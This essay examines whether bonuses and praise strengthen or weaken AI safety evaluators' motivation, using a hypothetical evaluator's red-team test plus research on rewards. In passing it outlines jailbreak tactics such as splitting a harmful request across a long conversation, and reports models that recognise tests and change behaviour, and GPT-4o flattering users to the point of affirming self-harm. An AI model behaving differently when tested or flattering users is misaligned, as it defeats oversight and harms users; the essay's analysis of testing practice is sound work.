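# Does recognition for safety testing strengthen or weaken the motivation of evaluators at AI developers?

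## What do safety evaluators do, and what does it mean to crowd motivation in or out?

Safety evaluators at AI developers test models for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. They do much of this work before a release, and their results help the company decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions. A large part of the job is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm. Like other employees, evaluators receive pay, promotion, credit and praise. These rewards do not necessarily make them test better, because psychologists and economists have found that a reward can strengthen a person's own reasons for doing a task well (crowding in) or weaken them (crowding out).

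Either effect would be hard to spot in this job, because nobody can easily check how hard an evaluator looked.

### One test, from plan to report

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer wants to release a new model in two weeks. Dana, an evaluator, has nine working days to find out whether the model's safeguards stop it from helping someone break into a hospital's computer network.

Dana cannot test every kind of request, so she has to choose what to look for, and her choice limits what she can find. A user might ask for finished attack software, help adapting a published exploit, or a convincing email to a nurse. The request might come in English or Indonesian, in one message or spread over two hundred, through a chat window or through an agent that runs commands by itself. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls risk coverage "a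 design decision rather than a discovery". Its review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods found instructions that ranged from an open invitation to surface any harmful behaviour to a single named risk, with time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks.

She then starts testing the model, which refuses her direct requests. She rewords them, claims to be the hospital's own security contractor, and splits the attack into harmless-looking steps. She leaves an automated attacker running overnight and reads a sample of its 4,000 attempts in the morning. (Real developers also combine human and automated testing. OpenAI's September 2026 safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes internal and external testing alongside automated red-teaming.) On the fourth day she discovers that the model will help if she spreads the steps across a long conversation. Engineers fix the gap and she tests it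 again. In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a red-teamer at a Chinese technology company describes a similar routine. He reads up on new threats, designs a test plan with colleagues, sets up the environment, simulates attacks, analyses the results and writes a report with suggested improvements.

By the seventh day, Dana's new attempts are finding nothing. A better test would run the model on a mock hospital network, but she would need two days to build one and might still find nothing. She can't tell whether she has searched enough. Companies make this judgement too. Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company may skip some high-effort investigations, such as uplift trials, for models that do not push the frontier, because the work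 is unlikely to change the risk assessment. An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a harmful task. Anthropic's reasoning seems sensible, but it relies on a guess about what the skipped work would have found.

Finally, Dana writes the report. She could write that she found one flaw, that engineers fixed it, that she found no others in English conversations of up to two hundred messages, and that she did not test other languages or the model acting as an agent. Or she could write, "Tested for network attacks. One flaw found and fixed." Both versions are true, but readers can learn what she didn't test only from the longer one. Here, thorough testing means a serious search across the relevant ways a model could fail, with honest reporting of what the tester did and did not find. Perfunctory testing satisfies a formal requirement without a serious search.

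### What her manager can see

Suppose a colleague, Tom, gets the same assignment for the next model. He reruns Dana's old prompts, finds nothing and files his report on the second day. His manager now has a null result, the result of a test that found no problem. That could be because the model is safe or because Tom barely looked.

After a workshop on AI testing, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, likewise treats the worst behaviour testers find as only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

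A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the quality of the search. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a serious flaw, and *d* the chance that a test finds the flaw if it is there. After a null result, the chance that a flaw remains is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If *p* is 30%, the remaining risk is about 4% after a thorough test that would catch nine flaws in ten, but about 28% after a perfunctory test that would catch only one in ten. The manager may read the same sentence in both cases and cannot directly observe *d*.

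Using the same made-up numbers, suppose the manager thinks Tom is equally likely to have tested thoroughly or perfunctorily. If Tom reports a real flaw, the probability that he was thorough rises to 90%. If he reports nothing, the probability that he was perfunctory rises only from 50% to 57%. A finding is therefore good evidence of effort and a null result is weak evidence either way, which gives the manager a reason to reward findings. But a thorough evaluator in this example finds nothing 73% of the time, and that share grows as models get safer.

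The manager could instead count hours, prompts or computing time, which all leave records, but 4,000 prompts may all be versions of one idea. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes testers with limited time who kept probing the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there. Harder areas may have gone untested.

A second opinion is of limited help. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a catastrophic attack, two put it on a par with a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it zero, the bottom of the scale. Since experts can disagree this much about one model, a gap between Dana's results and Tom's does not prove that Tom was slacking. Formal scores might settle such disputes, but *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of Anthropic's most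 important assessments have drifted from formal tests towards "vibe checks" because models keep reaching the top scores on the formal tests. Such a shift would make an evaluator's work harder for others to see, because the verdict would rest more on judgement.

Evaluators can also find few problems because their instructions are poor, even if they work hard. In the simulations that accompany their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues gave the same automated attacker 45 different sets of instructions and launched 22,500 attacks. Success rates varied with the wording. For example, instructions that named the risk very broadly or very precisely did better than those in between, and instructions that included examples of harm were associated with more successful attacks. The attacker was a language model with fixed settings, so differences in effort cannot explain these results. A human evaluator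 given poor instructions could therefore look lazy without being so.

Models can also make test results unreliable. Some recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, and the Singapore Consensus reports that the testing group Apollo Research found so much of this behaviour in one Claude model that it could not treat its own results as reliable evidence. Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities are also hard to interpret. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that readers often cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability, the testers failed to draw it out, or nobody pushed hard enough on the safeguards. They add that companies often run and review these tests under intense time pressure. A thin report may therefore come from a rushed evaluator rather than an indifferent one.

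A failure after release does not always mean that the testing was careless. In April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed that a version of its model GPT-4o flattered users to the point of affirming unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Diligent testers could have missed this because they were looking for something else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some faults in AI agents may show up only in real use, so no pre-release test would have caught them.

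*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) proposes a partial remedy from content moderation, which is to sort evaluation results into a finding, no finding, and "uninformative". Evaluators must decide how to distinguish the last two before seeing any data. Under that rule, Tom's two days would probably count as uninformative, and Dana's untested languages certainly would.

### Enjoying the puzzle and believing in the purpose

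If managers cannot see thoroughness, they depend on evaluators wanting to be thorough. Psychologists distinguish several reasons why someone might.

Intrinsic motivation means doing a task because it is interesting or satisfying in itself. Simply Psychology's *Extrinsic vs. Intrinsic Motivation* quotes a definition by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, in which an intrinsically motivated person acts for the fun or the challenge rather than because of outside pressures or rewards. Extrinsic motivation means doing a task for a separate consequence, such as pay, status or avoiding blame.

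That division does not clearly cover work that someone neither enjoys nor is made to do. Dana, for example, may find her two hundredth rewording of a refused request boring but write it anyway because she thinks hospitals should be safe from attack. Ryan and Deci (2000) addressed such cases in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* by arguing that extrinsic motivation varies in how autonomous it is, and can reflect either outside control or a person's own self-regulation. Here, internalised motivation means the autonomous kind, in which a person does a task because they accept its purpose as their own, even if they do not enjoy it. The idea is part of self-determination theory, which holds that motivation depends on three needs: autonomy, competence and connection with others.

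An evaluator can be motivated by both enjoyment and a sense of purpose. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the winter of 2022–23 and found that they were motivated by curiosity and fun, along with some concern about harm. The red-teamer who described his working day to Ren and colleagues called the work "very meaningful", which sounds more like purpose than enjoyment.

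This distinction affects how far older research applies to evaluators. The classic experiments on the undermining effect, in which people freely choose an interesting task less after being rewarded for it, mostly concern enjoyment. They apply fairly directly to an evaluator who loves the puzzle. But much careful testing is boring, and the experiments apply less to an evaluator who does it out of conscientiousness.

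### What recognition can look like

Recognition means praise, awards, named credit or status given for work, with or without money attached. "Recognising" Dana could therefore mean very different things, and they need not have the same effect. Five differences matter most:

- Money or symbol. Her company could pay her a bonus, or give her a trophy or a line in the system card. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2026 used fixed payments, prize money and plain appeals to contribute to AI safety. Outside experts sometimes get "clout" or bragging rights instead of dollars, according to Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*.
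- Public or private. A manager can thank her in an email or in front of the whole company. Public praise also tells her colleagues what the company values, and whom it did not praise.
- Announced or unexpected. She can work towards a prize only if she knows about it. A surprise thank-you cannot have shaped the test it rewards, though it may shape the next one.
- Individual or team. Dana found the flaw, but a colleague built the automated attacker and an engineer closed the gap.
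- Contingency, or what the reward depends on. It might depend on taking part, on finishing, or on reaching a standard.

For evaluators, contingency is probably the most important of these, because a reward could depend on almost any standard. A company could reward Dana for handing in a report on time, for finding a severe flaw, or for covering her test plan and stating its gaps. A bonus for finding severe flaws would depend partly on her skill and partly on how flawed the model was. If the bonus were for punctual reports, she and Tom would receive the same amount even though he did a fraction of the work.

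### Crowding out, crowding in and two look-alikes

Suppose Dana tests long conversations in several languages because she thinks it matters. Her company then starts paying evaluators $2,000 for each severe flaw they find. This could affect her work in several ways.

Crowding out would mean that the bonus weakens the evaluator's own motivation. She comes to see testing as something she does for the money, and she searches less than she used to on assignments without a bonus. Crowding in would mean that the bonus strengthens that motivation. She takes the bonus as a sign that the company cares about what she finds, and she searches harder, even on assignments without one.

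Effort substitution works differently from crowding out, though the two can look alike. Dana cares as much as she ever did, but she moves her hours to the work that earns her more money. She spends more time on areas where severe flaws are likely and cuts her careful account of what she left untested to a line.

She might also game the measure by reporting one flaw as three or arguing that a moderate flaw is severe. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, warn against treating red-teaming as a hunt for as many clever "gotcha" flags as possible. A bonus per flaw could lead her to do this even if her motivation hasn't weakened.

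These can be hard for a manager to tell apart, since in each bad case the count of flaws may go up while the testing gets worse. Removing the bonus is one way to distinguish them. If Dana had only shifted her effort or padded her count, she should go back to working as she did before the bonus, but if the bonus had crowded out her motivation, she should test less thoroughly than she did then, at least for a while. The comparison requires a record of how thoroughly she tested before the bonus, which her manager could not observe.

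Crowding out refers to a loss of a person's own motivation, not of total effort. A large enough bonus could weaken Dana's interest in the work and still get her to work more hours for as long as the payments last. Her work would suffer in the areas the bonus does not cover, which in this job could include most of what makes a test thorough.

### How much direct evidence there is

As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure how recognition changes the motivation of evaluation staff at AI developers.

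The most closely related research addresses other questions or other groups of people. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China, including company staff, contractors and university researchers. Inie and colleagues spoke to people who attacked models publicly, at a time when professional red teams for language models barely existed. In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisers ask what incentives and disincentives participants have, but they do not measure the effects of those incentives. In a 2026 review, they list incentives among thirteen ways in which exercises differ, but mark that one "not applicable" in their simulations because the attackers were programs. Gillespie and colleagues, from Microsoft's research arm, complain that the public knows "precious little" about how companies carry out this work or whom they enlist, and their essay is not based on a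 particular empirical study.

Any answer therefore has to be inferred from experiments on rewards and from evidence about people in comparable jobs. These comparisons are least reliable for the most unusual part of Dana's work, the days spent searching without finding anything.

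## Which rewards weaken interest in a task, and which strengthen it?

Until about 1970, most experimental psychologists would have expected a bonus not to harm Dana's own motivation. Behaviourism, then the dominant school, explained behaviour by the rewards and punishments that follow it. On this view, paying people to do something should make them do it more often, and when the payments stop, they should gradually return to their old rate rather than fall below it.

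But animals explore and play without any reward, and *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) recounts that experimenters found rewards could disrupt such activity in primates. Edward Deci, then a doctoral student, tested whether the same could happen in people. His experiments led to self-determination theory, which he developed with Richard Ryan. Because Ryan co-wrote the paper, it is an insider's account of the experiments, though it is unusually blunt about their flaws.

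### What people do when nobody is paying

To measure interest without asking about it, Deci left people alone with a task and other things to do. He gave them no external reason to continue the task and had someone secretly time how long they kept working on it. Psychologists call this the free-choice measure and treat a longer time as a sign of stronger intrinsic motivation.

Edward Deci published three experiments in 1971 in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*. In the first, 24 undergraduates worked on Soma puzzles, fitting solid blocks together to match a drawing. Each student came to three sessions on different days. Partway through each session, the experimenter made an excuse to leave the room for eight minutes, and the student could go on with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else.

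In the second session, one group earned a dollar for every puzzle they solved. In the third, Deci told them that the budget had covered only one paid session. The paid students spent much less time on the puzzles in the third break than in the first. Time also fell among the students who had never heard of any payment, but by less. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant, and the paid students may have stopped because they were annoyed at losing the money rather than because they had lost interest.

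The second experiment took place at a college newspaper, where two teams of four students wrote headlines on separate shifts. For three weeks Deci paid one team fifty cents a headline, then said that the money had run out. Over the following weeks, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the team that had lost its payments barely improved and tended to miss more shifts. Writing headlines is closer to a job than solving puzzles is, but the experiment compared only two small teams, and speed is a doubtful sign of interest. Tom filed his report on the second day, but that doesn't show that he cares more about testing than Dana does.

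In the third experiment, Deci repeated the puzzle sessions with praise instead of money. He told students who solved a puzzle that they had done very well and that many others had not finished it. He told those who failed that the puzzle was very difficult and that they had been making good progress. Over the three sessions, interest held steady among the students he praised and fell among those he did not.

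Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a similar pattern in children in 1973. They promised some children a "good player award" for drawing and let others draw without mentioning an award. Days later, when the children could play as they pleased, those who earned the promised award spent significantly less time drawing. Children who received the same award as a surprise did not lose interest. This matters for the annoyance objection because the children who lost interest had received everything they were promised, and nobody had cut their pay.

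In 1972, Deci answered some of the other objections with a simpler design. He assigned people at random to different rewards and measured free-choice time once, at the end, which avoided the earlier problem of groups that differed from the start. Paying people to solve puzzles again lowered their free-choice time, but paying them just to turn up did not. An evaluator's salary is more like the payment for turning up than the dollar per puzzle, since it doesn't depend on what any one test finds.

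### Two explanations

Deci's explanation, cognitive evaluation theory, later became part of self-determination theory. It builds on the psychologist Richard de Charms's distinction between feeling like the "origin" of one's actions and feeling like a "pawn" moved by outside forces. According to cognitive evaluation theory, a reward can affect interest in two ways.

The first concerns autonomy. Before the bonus, Dana tests long conversations because she wants to know what will happen. Once the company offers $2,000 for each severe flaw, she may start to feel that she is testing because of the offer rather than her own curiosity. Deci called this the controlling aspect of a reward and predicted that it would lower intrinsic motivation.

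The second concerns competence. Dana can also learn from a reward that she did something difficult well, and people tend to enjoy what they feel good at. Deci predicted that this informational aspect would raise intrinsic motivation. It can also lower motivation, since an evaluator who misses the bonus may conclude that she is bad at her job.

Most rewards have both a controlling and an informational aspect, and the balance between them determines whether the reward weakens or strengthens interest. People who receive a dollar per puzzle learn something about their skill, but it is hard for them to experience the dollar as anything other than payment. Deci's praise gave people the same information about their skill without paying them.

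Lepper, Greene and Nisbett preferred another explanation, the overjustification effect. People work out why they do things partly by looking at their own behaviour and its circumstances. A child who draws for no reward concludes that she likes drawing, but if she was promised an award, she can also explain her drawing by the award and so gives less weight to her liking for it. This conclusion about her own motives weakens her interest, even if she felt no pressure.

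Both explanations fit the finding that promised rewards do more harm than unexpected ones. Kou Murayama and colleagues tested this in 2010 with Japanese volunteers who played an enjoyable stopwatch game in a brain scanner. One group played for money that depended on their success, while the other unexpectedly received a similar sum afterwards. The first group then spent less of its free time on the game. In a second session, when nobody could earn anything, the brain areas that respond to reward were also less active in that group. Since both groups received similar sums, the difference came from having played for the money.

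In a 2008 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, toddlers of about 20 months helped adults by fetching things that were out of reach. Those who had received a toy for helping later helped less often than those who had received praise or no response at all. Toddlers seem unlikely to review the possible reasons for their own behaviour and discount one of them, which counts somewhat against overjustification as the whole explanation. But it is also hard to find out whether a toddler feels controlled by a reward. Both processes could well be at work in adults.

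How a developer should reward evaluators depends on why rewards weaken their interest. If Dana loses interest because she feels pushed, her company could offer the same bonus but leave her free to decide what to test. If she loses interest because the bonus is an obvious reason for working, that freedom would help less, and the company would do better to thank her afterwards.

### How large the effects are

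By the late 1990s there were well over a hundred such experiments. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined 128 of them in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies statistically, and to do that it needs a common scale, because one experimenter counts seconds spent on puzzles and another counts drawings. The scale here is *d*:

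*d* = (average of the rewarded group − average of the unrewarded group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people in a group differ. Suppose that unrewarded people spend an average of four minutes of an eight-minute break on a puzzle, with a standard deviation of two minutes. A *d* of −0.40 would mean that rewarded people spend 48 seconds less on average. The two groups would still overlap a great deal. In a random pair with one person from each group, the rewarded person would show less interest about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the reward had no effect.

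The results depended on what people had to do to get the reward. The examples from evaluation work in this table are illustrations and were not part of the experiments.

| What the reward depends on | Example in an evaluator's job | Effect on free choice (*d*) | Effect on reported interest (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the task (engagement-contingent) | A payment for each day of testing | −0.40 | −0.15 |
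| Finishing the task (completion-contingent) | A payment for each report handed in | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Doing the task well (performance-contingent) | A payment for each severe flaw | −0.28 | No significant change |
| No reward beyond positive feedback | A remark that an attack was cleverly designed | +0.33 | +0.31 |

The order of the three negative effects on free choice fits cognitive evaluation theory. All three kinds of reward can feel controlling, but a reward for doing well is also evidence of competence, which should offset some of the harm. The three effects are close in size, though, and the gap between −0.40 and −0.36 is too small to read much into.

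People who had earned money for doing well spent less free time on the task, yet reported about as much interest as anyone else. They may not have noticed a change in their own interest, or the time they spent may also have depended on other things, such as tiredness after working harder for the money. A developer that surveys its evaluators about their motivation could therefore miss an effect that would show up in their behaviour.

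The early experiments were also too small to reliably detect effects of this size. An experimenter needs about a hundred people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of −0.40, and Deci's first experiment had 24 people in total. Ryan and colleagues concede that a journal would very likely reject the 1971 paper today, and the case for the undermining effect rests on the later studies.

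Most of those studies used children or students. Tangible rewards harmed children's interest more than college students', and praise helped it less. If that trend continues into working life, a bonus might harm an experienced evaluator's interest less than an undergraduate's, but the meta-analysis compared only children and students.

### Praise worded as pressure

Not all praise is informational. Someone who says "You should keep up the good work" is giving a compliment but also saying what they expect next.

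Ryan, Valerie Mims and Koestner tested this difference in 1983. They varied the kind of reward and the way the experimenter delivered it, and measured free choice. Praise that simply told people how well they had done increased their intrinsic motivation, but equally positive praise that put pressure on them did not. Rewards for doing the task, or for doing it well, were also more likely to lower free choice than no reward or one that did not depend on the task.

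A manager at an AI developer could put pressure on an evaluator while meaning only to praise her. If the manager says, "You kept the conversation going for two hundred messages and found something the automated attacker missed," Dana learns what she did well. If the manager says, "Brilliant find, we're counting on you for another before launch," she learns that she is expected to do it again by a deadline. Making the second remark in front of the whole company probably adds to the pressure, because a hundred colleagues now expect another find too.

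The effects of praise also vary around the average of +0.33. In one of Deci's 1972 experiments, praise raised the intrinsic motivation of men but not of women. He had not predicted this difference, and in samples that small it could easily have been due to chance.

### The dispute with Cameron, Pierce and Eisenberger

The best-known critics of this research came from within psychology. In 1994 Judy Cameron and W. David Pierce of the University of Alberta published a meta-analysis of about 100 studies and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. They found harm only when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task. After three sets of critics objected, Cameron and Pierce stood by their results in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996) and argued that teachers and employers could easily avoid the conditions that cause harm. That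 same year, Cameron and Robert Eisenberger argued in *American Psychologist* that the idea that rewards are generally harmful was a myth.

Two teams can reach opposite conclusions from much the same experiments because the result depends heavily on which experiments they average together. In the 1999 meta-analysis, praise had an average effect of +0.33 and payment for finishing had one of −0.36. An equal mix of experiments on the two would average almost zero, which would describe neither kind of reward well.

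Deci, Koestner and Ryan carried out their 1999 meta-analysis partly to answer the 1994 analysis. They rechecked its data and reported finding wrong numbers and experiments placed in the wrong categories. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect.

The critics responded with *Effects of reward on intrinsic motivation* (Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron, 1999), which reported that rewards increase people's sense of self-determination, the opposite of what Deci's account of control would suggest. They also argued that the effect on intrinsic motivation depends on what people must do to earn the reward. In their analysis, rewards for meeting vague standards reduced free choice, while rewards for doing better than other people increased it. They reasoned that a reward for a specific and demanding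 achievement shows people that the task matters, while a reward for almost anything suggests that it is trivial.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in *The undermining effect is a reality after all* that the finding about self-determination confused locus of control, which is whether people think they can affect an outcome, with locus of causality, which is whether they feel they are the source of their own actions. An evaluator paid a $2,000 bonus for each flaw she finds could score high on the first and low on the second, because she knows that the money depends on her work but also feels that it determines what she works on. The reply seems right that measuring locus of control gives little information about locus of causality.

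They did accept one new result, from six studies. When people know that someone will judge their performance against high standards, they are more intrinsically motivated if they get a reward than if they don't. This could matter more for evaluators than the small number of studies suggests. Most of the experiments compare people who get a reward with people who are left alone, but an employee whose manager reviews her work may face the same scrutiny whether or not she is rewarded.

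Cameron published a fourth meta-analysis in 2001. Deci, Ryan and Koestner replied in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001) that it appeared to contain the same kinds of errors as the first three, though they noted that she gave little detail about it. Ryan and colleagues now describe the debate as more or less closed in their favour. However, *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation More Smoke Than Fire* (2013), a later review, presents the critics' account alongside Deci's as one of several competing theories.

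The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that promising people a tangible reward for merely doing an interesting task tends to reduce the time they later choose to spend on it, and that praise tends to increase interest. They disagree about rewards for reaching a demanding standard, such as a bonus for each severe flaw an evaluator finds. The experimental evidence is therefore least settled on the scheme that a developer might find most tempting.

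### Interest, incentives and the quality of work

How long someone plays with blocks in an eight-minute break is very different from how well an employee tests a model. Other researchers have studied performance directly.

Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford combined 183 sets of results from schools, workplaces and physical activities, covering more than 212,000 people, in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014). People with more intrinsic motivation performed better, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45, which means that differences in motivation were associated with about 4% to 20% of the differences in performance. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity.

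In Dana's job, quantity means the number of prompts, and quality means the choice of which risks to cover and the honesty of the report. If the general pattern holds for evaluators, a company that relied on incentives could expect more prompts, but not necessarily better coverage.

Cerasoli and colleagues also found that intrinsic motivation mattered less to performance when incentives depended directly on performance, which they described as a kind of crowding out. This could happen without anyone losing interest in the task. If a company pays evaluators for each flaw they find, one who loves the work and one who is bored by it may look for flaws at a similar rate because both want the money. Interest would then predict less about their output. The finding is a correlation, so it cannot show whether the incentives reduced interest or only made it matter less to performance.

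Economists have tested whether financial incentives improve performance. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, collected 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics journals. They checked for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour striking results. A small, noisy experiment produces a statistically significant result only when its estimate happens to be large, so if insignificant results go unpublished, the noisiest published studies will tend to report the biggest effects. Cala and colleagues found this pattern and used it to estimate the effect a perfectly precise study would measure.

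After the correction, the effect of money on performance in field experiments was zero or tiny. In laboratory experiments, the correlation was 0.07, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.14. On the *d* scale, that correlation is roughly 0.14, or about 17 seconds in the puzzle example.

The near-zero average effect gives little reason to expect a bonus to make evaluators test much better, but it does not prove that bonuses crowd out motivation. The money might have encouraged people and reduced their interest equally, or it might have done little of either. Cala and colleagues point out that the average effect was also near zero for unappealing tasks, where people should have had little interest to lose. They suggest that thinking about a reward could distract people from the work, and that poor measures of performance could hide real effects.

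According to Cala and colleagues, none of the older psychological meta-analyses corrected for publication bias, including the one behind the figures of −0.40 and +0.33. The true effects, both negative and positive, could therefore be smaller.

A reward can have a different effect while it is still on offer. In *The effect of choice and reward on motivation and performance*, Hendijani and Steel (2026) gave 270 students and graduates in Tehran a memory test with a fixed time limit and no chance to go back. Those who could earn a reward based on their score spent longer on the test and got more answers right than those who could not, whether the experimenters made the reward prominent or kept it in the background. Eye-tracking showed that people who looked more at material connected with the reward did better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewards simply distract.

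These findings do not contradict Deci, who never denied that people work for money while they are being paid. Hendijani and Steel did not measure what their participants would have done afterwards without pay. They do argue that undermining is usually temporary and appears shortly after an experimenter suddenly takes a reward away, although the children in the drawing study still showed it days later. But an employer that pays the same bonus every year never creates the situation in which most experimenters have observed the effect.

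For evaluators, the closest equivalent of a free-choice period may be the work that no reward covers. On the seventh day, Dana could start two days of work on a mock hospital network that will probably reveal nothing, and nobody would know if she skipped it. If a bonus for flaws has weakened her interest, the effect could appear in that decision while the bonus is still in force. This is a conjecture, since the experiments measured what people did in their free time after a task, not whether they neglected parts of the task itself.

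### From enjoyable puzzles to work with a purpose

Soma puzzles have no purpose beyond enjoyment, so a student who stops enjoying them has no reason to carry on. Concern for the hospitals still gives an evaluator a reason to continue when the work bores her.

A person may begin a dull task only because somebody requires it and come to believe in it later, a process called internalisation. Xie, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Extrinsic motivation and student engagement in higher education*, set out the four stages that researchers usually distinguish. All four are forms of extrinsic motivation, and they run from the least autonomous to the most:

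- External regulation. Dana runs the Indonesian prompts because her manager checks that she has.
- Introjected regulation. She runs them because she would feel guilty or ashamed if a flaw turned up there later. The pressure now comes from inside, but it is still pressure.
- Identified regulation. She runs them because she thinks it is important that people in Indonesia are safe too.
- Integrated regulation. She runs them because being careful is part of who she is.

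The last two count as internalised motivation. According to Ryan and colleagues, people move towards these when those around them meet their needs for autonomy, competence and connection.

It is harder to say whether rewards weaken a wish to do good as they weaken enjoyment. The toddlers helped less often after they got a toy, which suggests that rewards can. Cala and colleagues also found that money improved school grades and prosocial behaviour, such as giving blood, even less than it improved performance in games and paid work, although the differences were small.

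On the other hand, an evaluator's sense of purpose can outlast a reward even if her enjoyment does not. The hospitals are just as vulnerable after the company withdraws its bonus, so an evaluator who enjoys the puzzle less can carry on out of conviction. A reward would weaken that conviction only if it changed what she believes about the work or how far she feels it is hers. A bonus that covers only a few risks might make the work feel less like hers, because she has less say in what to test.

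Experiments give mixed evidence about how much choice would matter. In a 2013 study by Dominguez and colleagues, children aged four to six ate more vegetables when they could choose which ones to eat. Eating vegetables is more like the dull parts of testing than solving a Soma puzzle is. But in Hendijani and Steel's memory test, letting people choose had no significant effect on effort or scores, which the researchers attributed to the strict rules and the time limit. An evaluator with nine working days before a release may be in a situation more like the memory test.

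Xie and colleagues studied internalisation by surveying 943 Chinese undergraduates. Students with more extrinsic motivation were more engaged and reported that their courses met more of their psychological needs. However, the measure of extrinsic motivation combined all four stages, so a student who had made the purpose of the course her own would score high on it without caring about rewards. The findings therefore don't show that rewards help.

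Xie and colleagues cite earlier research in which intrinsic motivation tended to be lower with financial rewards and higher with recognition and social rewards. This agrees with the experiments on money and praise, but the rewards may not have caused the difference, since employers may offer more money for work that people dislike. Field experiments in which employers give awards to some staff and not others can better test whether rewards affect motivation.

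Recognition is difficult in evaluation work because people need to feel competent, and a null result gives them little evidence that they are. In his third experiment, Deci praised students who had failed to solve a puzzle by telling them that it was hard and that they had been making progress. He could do so because he had chosen the puzzles and could watch the students work. Dana's manager doesn't know whether there was a flaw to find, and would have to look closely at how she searched before honestly telling her that she had searched well.

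## How do economists explain rewards that backfire?

Economists usually assume that people do more work for a larger reward, so they were puzzled by cases where the opposite happened. In a survey that Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published in 1997, Swiss citizens' support for a nuclear waste site in their own community fell by half when the offer included public compensation. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents picked up their children late from day care more often after the centres began fining them for it.

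Deci's cognitive evaluation theory would explain rewards that backfire by a feeling of being controlled. The economists' models don't include that feeling. The people in them like money, don't dislike rewards in themselves, and reason sensibly about what they see, but a reward can still lead them to do less or worse work.

### What an employee can infer from a bonus

Someone who hears that a job pays unusually well may wonder what is wrong with it. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, built a model on this suspicion. An employee decides whether to take on a task. If she tries, she succeeds with probability *q*. Success is worth *V* to her for its own sake, and the employer adds a bonus *b*. The effort costs her *c*, which covers how hard or tedious the task is. If she knew *c*, she would take on the task whenever

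*q*(*V* + *b*) ≥ *c*.

Her intrinsic motivation would be *qV* − *c*, the bonus would add *qb*, and a bonus could only help.

In the model, however, the employer knows *c* and the employee can only guess at it. An employer who knows that the task is unpleasant worries that the employee suspects this too, and so offers a larger bonus. An employer who knows that the task is pleasant can expect most people to accept it with little or no bonus. The employee understands this, so a larger bonus raises both the reward for accepting and how unpleasant she expects the task to be.

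Suppose Dana's manager asks her to test a new voice feature. She thinks she has a 50% chance of finding something useful, which she would value at $1,000, and expects the effort to cost her the equivalent of $400. Her expected benefit is $500, so she would do it without a bonus. Then the manager promises her $200 if she succeeds. Her expected benefit rises to $600, but the offer makes her suspect that the job is more unpleasant than she thought, and she raises her estimate of the cost to $550. She still accepts. If the company later drops the bonus, her expected benefit returns to $500 but her estimate of the cost stays at $550, so she turns down work she would once have done without a bonus.

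The bonus thus encourages effort while it is on offer and discourages it afterwards, as Deci found with his puzzles. One objection is that Dana will discover the true cost by doing the work. Bénabou and Tirole answer that some people never start and that costs vary from one occasion to the next. They add that people may instead infer from a bonus how likely they are to succeed or how valuable success would be, and may not find out whether they were right until much later. This last answer fits evaluators well, because they can't tell from a null result whether there was anything to find.

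The same reasoning applies to threats. A company's threat to punish careless work improves behaviour when employees expect to be caught. When they know that nobody is watching, the threat's only remaining effect is to convey bad news about the task, and they may behave worse than they would have without it. Much of an evaluator's search goes unwatched, so the harm could appear while the scheme is still running.

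For a reward to backfire in this way, the employer must know something that the employee doesn't, and must be more inclined to offer the reward when the news is bad. Bénabou and Tirole expect the first condition to hold less often at work than at school, because employers tend to offer the same terms to everyone with the same job description and much about the job is already public. An experienced evaluator probably knows more about the tedium of a test than the executive who approves the bonus, but the executive may know more about whether the results will affect the release. A bonus could make evaluators suspect that their findings matter little, or it could persuade them that the company wants to hear about flaws. In the second case, the model predicts crowding in. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a manager who leaves a fixed-salary job to lead a new project with performance pay,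 and takes the new terms as a sign of trust.

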